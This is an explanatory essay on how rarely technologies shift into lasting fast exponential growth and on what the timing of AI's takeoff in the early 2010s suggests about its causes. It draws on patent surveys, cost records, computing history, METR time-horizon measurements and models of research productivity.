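# Why exponential takeoffs in technology are rare, and what the timing of AI's takeoff shows about its causes

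## What an exponential takeoff is and how growth is measured

An exponential takeoff is a lasting change in a technology's progress from slow or irregular growth to fast exponential growth. Computing hardware went through one in the middle of the twentieth century. Artificial intelligence (AI) dates from the 1950s and had several long disappointing stretches before its takeoff in the early 2010s. Most technologies never go through one, even those that improve steadily for decades.

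### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year. The formula is

Q = Q0 · exp(kt)

where Q is the technology's performance (calculations per second per dollar, say), Q0 is its performance at the start, t is the time in years and k is the improvement rate. Q doubles when exp(kt) reaches 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / k, or roughly 0.69 / k. It is the same at every level: going from 1 to 2 takes as long as going from 1,000 to 2,000. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies instead of adding, exponential growth is a straight line, and k is its slope.

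With k = 0.125, performance doubles every 5.5 years and rises 3.5-fold in a decade. With k = 0.365, about the rate of integrated circuits, it doubles every 1.9 years and rises 38-fold in a decade. Over thirty years, performance rises 43-fold at the first rate and 57,000-fold at the second, although the second k is less than three times the first. Researchers usually quote k as a percentage, such as "36.5% a year", but compounding makes the actual annual gain about 44%. A rate at or above that of integrated circuits counts as fast growth.

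Solar panels are an example of the slower kind. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the price of a watt of solar capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The price fell 2,330-fold, which gives a k of about 0.136 and a halving about every five years. If it had fallen at the rate of integrated circuits, it would have dropped about a billionfold over the same 57 years.

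Many technologies improve exponentially, though solar has done so for unusually long. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 53 technologies and modeled each as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a fixed amount plus a random shock with a permanent effect. They tested the model by making forecasts from the data available at past dates and comparing them with actual costs. One formula for the size of the errors worked across many different technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had already found that exponential improvement over time predicts costs about as well as the older rule that costs fall with cumulative production. The two rules are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially too.

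Coal and American nuclear power are exceptions. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and Farmer and Lafond show nuclear power getting two or three times more expensive. The records also cover only technologies that somebody could measure. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) use patents to estimate rates for 1,757 technology domains, each a set of inventions that serve one function using one body of knowledge. They note that direct measurements cover less than 15% of US patents and hardly exist for software or clinical medicine. Where measurements exist, k stays roughly constant within a domain and differs widely between domains. So in AI's case, a high k that lasts needs a special explanation, but exponential growth itself does not.

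### A change of slope

In a takeoff, k rises and stays higher, so the line on the logarithmic chart bends upward and then runs straight at a steeper angle. Farmer and Lafond call any such change in trend a structural break. They found several clear breaks in their data, but not enough to ruin forecasts that extend the old line.

A discontinuity is a single jump equal to many years of earlier progress, after which the old growth rate resumes. In a takeoff, the growth rate itself rises. Suppose a technology with k = 0.125 improves tenfold overnight. That jump equals about 18 years of normal progress, and the technology then stays ten times ahead of its old trend. If k instead rises from 0.125 to 0.365, the change is harder to notice in the first year, but the technology is 11 times ahead of its old trend after a decade and about 120 times ahead after two.

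S-curves are harder to rule out. Growth along an S-curve starts out exponential, then slows and stops as it nears a ceiling, so early data cannot distinguish it from a true exponential. Studies of particular products often find S-curves. Singh and colleagues argue that these are mostly short stretches of a longer exponential, in which one company's components level off while someone else's design sets new records. They therefore track only record-breaking performance across a whole domain. The definition of a takeoff also includes the word "lasting" to exclude S-curves. Five years of rapid growth followed by a plateau would be an S-curve, and only later data can distinguish that from a takeoff.

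The term "takeoff" comes from economics. Walt Rostow, an American economic historian, wrote of the "take-off" of national economies in a 1956 article and then in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960). He meant the two or three decades in which an economy passes from near-stagnation to self-sustaining growth, and one of his conditions was a rise in investment from around 5% to more than 10% of national income. He dated Britain's take-off to the last two decades of the eighteenth century. Later economic historians, including Nicholas Crafts, found that British growth accelerated much more gradually, which is a reason for caution about dating any takeoff to a single year. Writers on AI safety use the same word for a separate question, how fast AI might improve once AI systems do the research on their own successors. That is the question relevant to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration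 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Inputs, efficiency and capability

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which process numbers representing text, images or sound through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (such as replacing negative totals with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. The multipliers are called parameters, and a large network has hundreds of billions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them. A program runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, adjusts them all accordingly and repeats the process with more examples. The trained network is called a model. A language model learns by predicting the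 next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this process takes. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with ten billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Most of these operations can run in parallel, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games that do thousands of small calculations at once.

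"AI growth" can mean growth in inputs, efficiency or capability. Inputs are the compute, money and researchers that developers put in. Efficiency is how much developers get from each unit of input. It includes both hardware operations per dollar and algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that this compute requirement falls about sixfold a year. Capability is what the finished model can do.

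Confusing total compute with efficiency distorts comparisons between AI and other technologies. In the formula as Singh and colleagues use it, Q is an "intensive" measure, such as watts per dollar, which does not rise merely because somebody buys more. Buying twice as many solar panels gives twice the watts but the same watts per dollar. Training compute is different because a company can raise it tenfold by spending ten times as much on the same chips. Total compute can therefore grow much faster than any chip improves, so the fair counterpart to the k of solar panels or transistors is the k of AI's efficiency.

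### Putting capability on one scale

Developers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. A benchmark score cannot pass 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. Once two models both score near 0% or near 100%, the test no longer distinguishes them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids these problems by measuring tasks by how long they take people to complete.

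METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score, and pays skilled professionals to attempt them. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve for the model's probability of success, p:

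log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

Here α reflects how able the model is, and β how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β). It measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone; models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon can still have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

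The fit does not use release dates (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*), so the exponential trend is a finding rather than something built into the method. In METR's data, the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which gives a k of about 1.3 per year.

Estimates of individual models' horizons are uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other lengths were estimates. The slope of the trend, which is what matters for identifying a takeoff, is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that a systematic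 error could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This is unsurprising, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope.

An error that varies with task length changes the slope of the trend line, and Nguyen and Fithian found one. They used models' successes and failures to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, had one of about an hour, so some of the steep rise between them is probably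 an artifact of measuring difficulty by human time.

The benchmark tasks are also self-contained and have clear right answers, unlike most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam, compares the charts with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. In those figures, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that continued, the two measures would differ in growth rate as well as level, but a few months at one company cannot establish that. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the 228-task suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty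 and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evaluations. The new suite has far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The other common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, does without human times and combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model m has one capability number C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

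score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (α) sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. In Epoch AI's example of two equally difficult tests, raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more points of capability on one and about 35 on the other. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together. Models that have taken several tests link those tests, so an early model and a recent one can be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every C and every D would change no prediction. The size of a point is also arbitrary. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

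A single number summarizes a model's capability only crudely. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images. Still, the index agrees fairly well with METR's measure, as capability on this scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. A linear rise in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. Whether capability grows exponentially depends on which measure is used, but a lasting change in slope should appear on either.

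Neither scale is much use for studying the years before the takeoff. METR's series begins with models from 2019, when AI had already been growing fast for most of a decade. Evidence about the start of the takeoff therefore has to come from older tests and from records of inputs and efficiency.

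## How often technologies enter fast exponential growth

In the widest survey of technological progress, Singh and colleagues estimate that 201 of 1,757 technology domains, about one in nine, improve faster than integrated circuits. The survey covers how fast technologies improve, not whether they ever sped up. It still limits how many could have taken off, because a technology that took off and kept going must be among the fast ones. The share that went from slow growth to fast is probably smaller than one in nine, since some of the 201 may have been fast from the start.

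### Estimating improvement rates from patents

The survey grew out of work that Christopher Magee, an MIT engineer and one of its three authors, began in 2003. He wondered how quickly other technologies improved compared with Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. "There were a lot of things that weren't going as fast," he told MIT News. For each technology, he had to choose a measure of performance and find enough past values to calculate a rate.

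By 2014 the collection had reached 28 domains. In *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*, Benson found exponential improvement in all of them. The rates included about 3.4% a year for the energy a battery stores per kilogram and about 36% for Moore's law. The collection later grew to 30 domains, but that is too few to show how common fast growth is, especially since they weren't chosen at random.

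The researchers therefore looked for signs of fast improvement in patent records. Benson found that the best sign was how often later patents cited a domain's patents within three years of publication. Its correlation with the improvement rate was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Domains with more patents did not improve faster, and neither did domains whose patents relied more on scientific papers.

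Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found a better predictor, called centrality. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, and a patent is central when many of the citation chains connecting older inventions to newer ones run through it. The researchers compared candidate predictors by repeatedly fitting each one to part of the measured data and checking its estimates against the rest. Centrality did best, and it accounts for 64% of the variance in measured improvement rates.

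Singh and colleagues applied this to almost the whole US patent system. They grouped patents into domains by whether they shared a class in both the American and international classification systems, since such patents usually concern the same technology. They then calculated the average centrality of each domain's patents and used it to predict the domain's k, with an equation fitted on the 30 measured technologies.

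The predictions run from 2% a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 216% for a class of systems that exchange information over several channels, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. Most are near the bottom of that range. Over 60% of domains improve at less than 12.5% a year, and 82.7% improve at less than 25%. Only the 201 fast domains exceed 36.5%. (Magee also quotes 42% for Moore's law, which is close to the yearly gain from doubling every two years, not a value of k.)

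### How reliable the estimate is

These rates are predictions, and the method leaves about a third of the variance among measured technologies unexplained. Equations of this kind tend to give estimates too close to the average, so true rates are probably more spread out than predicted ones, and the true share of fast domains could be somewhat above 11%. The very highest predictions are less trustworthy. The fastest technology in the cost records that Farmer and Lafond collected improved at 84% a year, far below the predicted 216%.

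Those cost records also provide a rough check on the survey. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. Only four of the 66, or 6%, improved faster than 36.5% a year: DNA sequencing (84%), hard disks (58%), transistors (50%) and DRAM memory chips (45%). Laser diodes were just below that rate at 36%, and all the others improved at 12% or less. But Farmer and Lafond used whatever records they could find, and about two-thirds of them concern chemicals. A collection with more electronics would have had a higher share of technologies above 36.5%.

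Singh and colleagues' data end in 2015, and they left out roughly 10,000 very small domains. The rest hold 97% of US patents, so the omission hardly affects a description of where most invention happens. It matters more for takeoffs, because a new technology starts with few patents. A field that took off in 2013 could be missing from the survey, or included with a rate that mostly reflects the years before its takeoff.

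### Choosing a reference class for AI

Fast domains are concentrated in computing and communications, where 106 of 174 domains are fast, compared with 95 of the survey's other 1,583. The cost records show the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

| Group | Technologies | Fast | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patent domains (Singh and colleagues) | 1,757 | 201 | 11% |
| Computing and communications | 174 | 106 | 61% |
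| Other patent domains | 1,583 | 95 | 6% |
| All cost records (Farmer and Lafond) | 66 | 4 | 6% |
| Electronic hardware | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Other cost records | 62 | 1 | 2% |

A base rate is the share of comparable cases in which something happened, so it depends on which cases count as comparable. This reference-class problem is severe for AI, because the base rate is 11% if AI is compared with technologies in general and 61% if it is compared only with computing technologies.

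Computing is the more natural class for AI, since AI systems are software. Magee told MIT News that the domains improving faster than integrated circuits are mostly software and algorithms, which may be partly because software is modular. But some technologies closely related to AI improve more slowly. Robotics, which shares many of AI's aims, improves at 18.5% a year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* column by Christopher Mims quoted in Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021). That is faster than most technologies but about half the rate of integrated circuits.

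The 61% figure is also too high for a field with AI's long history of slow, irregular progress. The relevant comparison is with computing technologies that had already been slow for decades, but the survey does not identify those. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten of the 106 fast computing domains had been fast from the beginning. About 11 would then have started slowly and sped up later, against 68 that never became fast, so only about 13% of the domains with a slow start would have taken off. The true figure could be higher or lower, but the estimate for a field that has been slow for a long time should be well below 61%.

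### Whether a technology's own rate changes

Singh and colleagues give each domain a single rate, k, so their method could not detect a takeoff within a domain. If k really is constant within a domain, takeoffs would come from new domains instead, when a technology with a higher k overtakes an older one that does the same job.

Suppose an old method performs 100 times better than a new one but improves at 3% a year, while the new one improves at 37%, both compounded continuously. The new method catches up in about thirteen and a half years. From then on, the record for best performance rises at 37% a year instead of 3%. On a logarithmic chart, the record appears to take off, although each method follows a straight line because its own rate never changes.

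Farmer and Lafond's forecasting tests suggest that rates of progress hold steady for a decade or two. Their forecasts improved as they used more history, up to 16 years, by roughly as much as a constant rate implies. If rates often changed, older data would have made the forecasts worse. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, so unexpected accelerations were not a common source of error. But many of the records are only 15 or 20 years long, which is too short to show a long slow period followed by a long fast one. Technologies that improved faster also had more erratic yearly changes, so a few unusually good years are weak evidence of a new trend.

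Computing has a long enough record for a better test. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at 1, which corresponds to adding two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds and multiplying them in about 80. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several. He used addition times for the early machines, broader formulas and instruction counts for the first decades of electronic computers, and standard test programs for recent ones.

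Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Computing improved by around 3% a year, about as fast as productivity in the whole economy. Growth then changed abruptly, and a statistical test placed the break in 1944, although neighboring years fit nearly as well. The table gives his estimates of how fast the cost of computing fell. These are logarithmic rates, so they can be compared directly with k.

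| Period | Fall in cost per year | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Hand calculation, mechanical and electromechanical machines |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | Vacuum tubes, then transistors |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | Transistors |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | Transistors, then microprocessors |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | Microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | Microprocessors |

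The early data are poor. Nordhaus considered the figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. Errors of that size could change the 0.6% figure considerably, but they could not create the break, because the speed of the median device rose about 70-fold between the 1940s and the 1950s alone.

The break of the 1940s fits the idea that takeoffs come from new technologies, because it coincided with the move from machines with moving parts to electronic ones built from vacuum tubes. Mechanical and electronic computing rely on different bodies of knowledge, so they are separate domains, and k could have been constant within each. Costs were already falling by 45% a year before anyone had built an integrated circuit, the technology now associated with fast growth.

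A new physical basis does not always bring a takeoff. Electromechanical calculators arrived around 1902, but growth stayed slow. Transistors and microprocessors later replaced vacuum tubes, but growth did not speed up when they first came in. From 1945 to 1980, costs fell by an average of 37% a year, almost exactly the threshold for fast growth used here.

The second acceleration, around 1985, is harder to reconcile with a constant rate. Microprocessors had been around since 1971 and no new physical basis for computing had appeared, yet the rate more than tripled. Some of the change could come from measurement, since Nordhaus moved from instruction counts to test programs during the 1980s. He checked the linked index by having a colleague time a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test,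 and 410 billion times as fast by the index. This close agreement is good evidence for the index over the whole period, but it doesn't show whether the index puts the acceleration in the right decade.

Light intensity is another case where a new physical basis brought a clear takeoff. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), a study by the research group AI Impacts, reports that the maximum intensity of artificial light was growing by about half a percent a year before an advance with argon flashes in 1943. It then grew by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years, mostly through increasingly intense lasers.

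The evidence of rising rates is weaker for weapons. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports a superexponential trend in small arms over about 800 years, meaning that the growth rate kept rising. But the study covers many families, from bows to modern firearms, so the rate could have been constant within each one. It also derived its performance measure and growth curve from the same historical data, which makes a smooth trend easier to find. Projectile energy alone does not follow such a trend.

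Rates within a domain are therefore steady enough for forecasts over a decade or two, but they are not fixed. In the two clearest takeoffs, computing in the 1940s and light intensity soon afterward, progress sped up when people began using a new physical method to do an old job. Two cases cannot show that all takeoffs work this way, but they suggest looking for the causes of AI's takeoff in a change of method as well as in faster improvement of the old methods.

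### Why counts of sudden jumps answer a different question

Historians of technology have more examples of sudden jumps than of takeoffs. Two projects have tried to count these jumps, called discontinuities, as a guide to what AI might do. Their figures are higher than most of those above, but they are for discontinuities rather than takeoffs.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the past rate of progress would predict. Suppose a technology has been gaining two units a year and stands at 600 units, then reaches 800 five years later. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with an established trend.

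The group found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities in a set of 37 trends. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. The ten events also included the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph and a new class of superconductors.

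About 32% of the trends had at least one such jump, but the trends were not a representative sample of technology in general. AI Impacts began with around 90 suggestions, many from people it had asked for examples of abrupt progress, and it also searched for pictures of graphs with sudden changes. Grace therefore treats the 32% as at most an upper bound for an arbitrary trend.

A forecaster tried to avoid this bias by starting from a general Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Of 50 technologies, 19 seemed to have had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. The forecaster rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. If a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, the share falls to 8%. These were quick personal judgments, based mostly on Wikipedia entries, by someone already interested in discontinuities.

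Critics gave reasons to think the estimate was too low and reasons to think it was too high. One critic looked at eight of the same technologies that AI Impacts had investigated, set aside a doubtful case, and found large, robust jumps in three of the other seven. This suggested that the assumed rate of one third was a little low. The same critic noted that the list mixed broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, any of which could jump, so the rate for a single technology would be lower. The forecaster then compared broad fields with narrow products and found big discontinuities in 24% of each. Another critic doubted that the exercise was useful at all, because with enough hindsight and enough variables, almost any development looks smooth on some graph, even if it surprised most people.

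Even with better counting, these figures would not give a base rate for takeoffs, because a jump can happen without any lasting change in growth. Airplanes got faster and flew farther year by year after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Alcock and Brown made the first nonstop crossing in 1919, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so years of steady improvement in airplanes appeared in the record as a single jump. Growth can also stop after a jump. Egyptian pyramid builders reached 146.5 meters within about a century of the first large jump in height, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

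Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them far easier to find in slow technologies. At half a percent a year, a century of progress multiplies performance by about 1.6, so a single good invention can be a large discontinuity. At the rate of integrated circuits, the multiple is about seven quadrillion, so even a thousandfold improvement overnight would fall far short of a century of progress.

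AI Impacts' treatment of new trends adds to the mismatch. When growth sped up and stayed fast, the researchers generally started a new trend at the third data point and counted later progress at that pace as normal. A 60-year takeoff could therefore count as one or two discontinuities, or as none if it began gradually.

Grace reports one figure closer to the question. By her quick count, 15 of 38 trends (39%) had a relatively sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She suggests checking the finding before relying on it. The 39% is certainly too high as a base rate for takeoffs, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to show abrupt progress. The count also includes changes that did not last or that still left growth slow.

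AI is an exception to the link between jumps and changes in growth. Grace examined two AI trends and found no substantial discontinuity in either. One was progress in computer chess, which was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. The other was accuracy in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The neural network AlexNet won the contest in 2012, at the start of AI's takeoff, but it was only a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend.

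## Why fast growth is hard to start and hard to keep up

In most technologies, changing one part disturbs others, so each gain takes more attempts than the last. Performance then grows exponentially only if the number of attempts does too, and somebody has to pay for them. Chips and a few other technologies partly avoid this problem because making them smaller improves them in several ways at once.

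### Improvement by trial and error

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple mathematical model of this process. A technology in the model is a set of parts or production steps, each with its own cost. One step might be moving a box across a room, which a factory could do with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Each part affects d parts, counting itself, so a higher d means a more complex design. Inventors repeat the same procedure over and over:

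1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the cluster of parts that it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for every part in the cluster.
4. Keep the changes if the cluster's total cost falls. Otherwise, go back to the old design.

Suppose a part affects only itself (d = 1) and each attempt to improve it yields a new cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If its current cost is 0.5, half of all attempts lower it. At 0.25, only a quarter do. Each success halves the cost on average but also doubles the wait for the next one. In the long run, cost is inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

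If a part affects five parts, all five costs change at once, and one good draw doesn't help if the other four are bad. Once the cluster is cheap, the chance of success is proportional to the fifth power of its cost. Halving the cost therefore makes success 32 times rarer. The general rule is

cost ∝ attempts^(−1/(γd))

where γ is the difficulty of improving a single part. With γ = 1, all costs are equally likely. With γ = 2, cheap versions are rarer, and the chance of drawing a cost below 0.1 is one in 100 instead of one in ten.

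To halve the cost, inventors must multiply the total number of attempts by 2^(γd). With γ = 1, that means doubling the total when d = 1 and multiplying it by 32 when d = 5. If a technology with d = 5 reached its present cost after 100 attempts, its cost will halve when the total reaches 3,200 and halve again at 102,400.

The formula does not include the number of parts, so a machine with a million parts can eventually improve as fast as one with ten, if each part affects the same small number of others in both machines. When γd = 3, costs fall by about 20% with each doubling of attempts. Studies of manufacturing often find the same rate, using the total number of units produced as a stand-in for attempts.

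The parts of a real design improve at different rates, and the slowest part limits how fast the total cost can fall. Suppose two parts cost $50 each, and one halves in cost every year while the other never changes. After five years, the total has fallen from $100 to about $52, and it can never go below $50. In the model, a part can get cheaper when inventors pick it or another part that affects it. Its long-run rate of improvement depends on the smallest cluster that includes it, because attempts to improve small clusters succeed most often. The part whose smallest cluster is largest improves most slowly, and it eventually makes up most of the total cost.

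McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design with one such bottleneck. Costs stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply on the rare occasions when the bottleneck improved. A technology can therefore look stagnant while most of its parts are improving.

The model leaves a lot out. Engineers do better than the model's random search because they learn from past attempts and use scientific knowledge. They also redesign products so that parts interfere less with one another, whereas the model keeps d fixed. McNerney and colleagues suggested measuring d in real designs and comparing it with historical rates of improvement, but they did not do so.

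### Why steady growth needs rising effort

With a constant number of attempts per year, progress in the model slows down. If a technology with γd = 1 has been under development for one year, its cost next halves by the end of year two, then by the end of years four, eight and 16. With γd = 5, the next three halvings come at the end of years 32, 1,024 and 32,768.

For a technology to improve at a steady exponential rate k, total attempts must grow at a rate g = γdk. The table shows how fast attempts must grow for a technology to improve as fast as integrated circuits (k = 0.365), assuming γ = 1.

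| Design complexity (d) | Attempts needed to halve cost | Required growth in one year | Required growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 1.4-fold | 38-fold |
| 3 | 8 times as many | 3-fold | 57,000-fold |
| 5 | 32 times as many | 6.2-fold | 84 million-fold |

Few industries could sustain even the spending growth required at d = 3. Spending can grow somewhat more slowly if attempts get cheaper, for example when engineers test designs on a computer instead of building them. But the formula implies that lasting fast growth is unlikely for any technology whose parts interact heavily.

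A single increase in funding does not produce a takeoff, because the long-run k depends on how fast effort grows, not on how large it is. Doubling the number of attempts per year makes improvements arrive sooner, but k will rise and stay higher only if effort starts growing faster or a new design lowers γd.

McNerney and colleagues do not model where the money comes from, but sales are an obvious source. Suppose each 1% gain in performance brings in enough money for ε% more attempts per year. If ε equals γd, growth is exponential and sustains itself. If ε is smaller, growth slows, and if it is larger, growth accelerates until something else runs out. To sustain exponential growth, a technology with γd = 5 would need 32 times as many attempts per year each time its performance doubled, and hardly any market grows that much when a product improves.

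Starting is harder still, because an early version is often too poor to sell, so someone other than ordinary customers must pay to develop it. The American military and space programs bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, at prices few private customers would have paid. Research grants can also fund this early work. Jeffrey Funk, who studies the economics of technology, and Christopher Magee found in a 2015 paper that several technologies, including organic transistors, improved rapidly in laboratories before anyone produced them commercially.

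### Evidence on research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures how much effort exponential growth takes in practice. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If a constant number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially, research productivity would stay constant.

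Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year from 1971 to 2014, halving roughly every ten years. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year over that period, but research effort rose 18-fold. Productivity still fell eightfold if we count only the spending most closely related to semiconductors. It also fell for crops, where growth was much slower. Research on corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields of the main American crops only roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

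Bloom and colleagues then estimate how quickly progress gets harder, using the equation

growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · S

where A is performance, S is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β does the same job as γd in the design-complexity model. For chips it is only 0.2, the lowest value among the technologies they studied, so each doubling of the transistor count made the next percentage gain about 15% harder. For corn, β is as high as 7.2, and a doubling of yield would make the next percentage gain nearly 150 times harder. For the American economy as a whole, it is 3.4.

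Each improvement in chips made the next only slightly harder, but research productivity still fell quickly because the industry expanded research so much. The industry could pay for this expansion because demand for better chips was strong.

Some critics reject exponential growth as the standard of comparison. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had gone through about 25 doublings, so it isn't surprising that doubling an enormous transistor count takes more researchers than doubling a small one. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, makes a similar point with corn. From 1980 to 2008, a roughly constant research effort added about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, so the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1% as yields rose. This objection matters for how economists describe research, but an exponential takeoff is defined by percentage growth.

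Other critics argue that Bloom and colleagues look too narrowly. According to Clancy, Guzey and Rischel think progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology, such as cars replacing horses, so falling returns within each kind matter less. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that patents per unit of research rose at American companies over 45 years, but the same growth in patents came with less company growth than before. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, though, since a company can patent smaller advances than it used to.

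Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that returns to research in American manufacturing had risen, but that innovations were also becoming obsolete faster. They accept that narrow fields can run low on ideas, and give transistor counts as an example. Clancy also finds few exceptions to the rule that constant percentage growth takes rising effort. So the dispute over the whole economy doesn't change the main point about individual technologies.

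However, returns sometimes rise before they fall. Bloom and colleagues found that the years of life saved per cancer publication or clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell. Neither their equation nor the design-complexity model allows for such a rise.

### Technologies that gain from being made smaller

A β of 0.2 for chips is lower than the design-complexity model seems to permit. Every part affects at least itself, so d cannot be below 1, and with γ = 1, γd cannot be either. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, add a factor that helps explain the difference. Their formula for a domain's improvement rate is

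k = A · K / d

Here K is the growth rate of a pool of ideas that all technologies share, and d again measures interactions. A is now a scaling factor, the percentage gain in performance from a 1% change in some dimension of the design.

A blast furnace's capacity depends on its volume, while its cost depends mostly on its surface area. Capacity per dollar therefore rises in proportion to its width, so A = 1. Halving the width of every feature on a chip makes room for about four times as many transistors in the same area. The transistors also switch faster and take up less height, so calculations per second in a given volume rise at least eightfold, and A is at least 3. A thousandfold improvement requires making a furnace a thousand times as wide, but only requires shrinking a chip's features to a tenth of their width.

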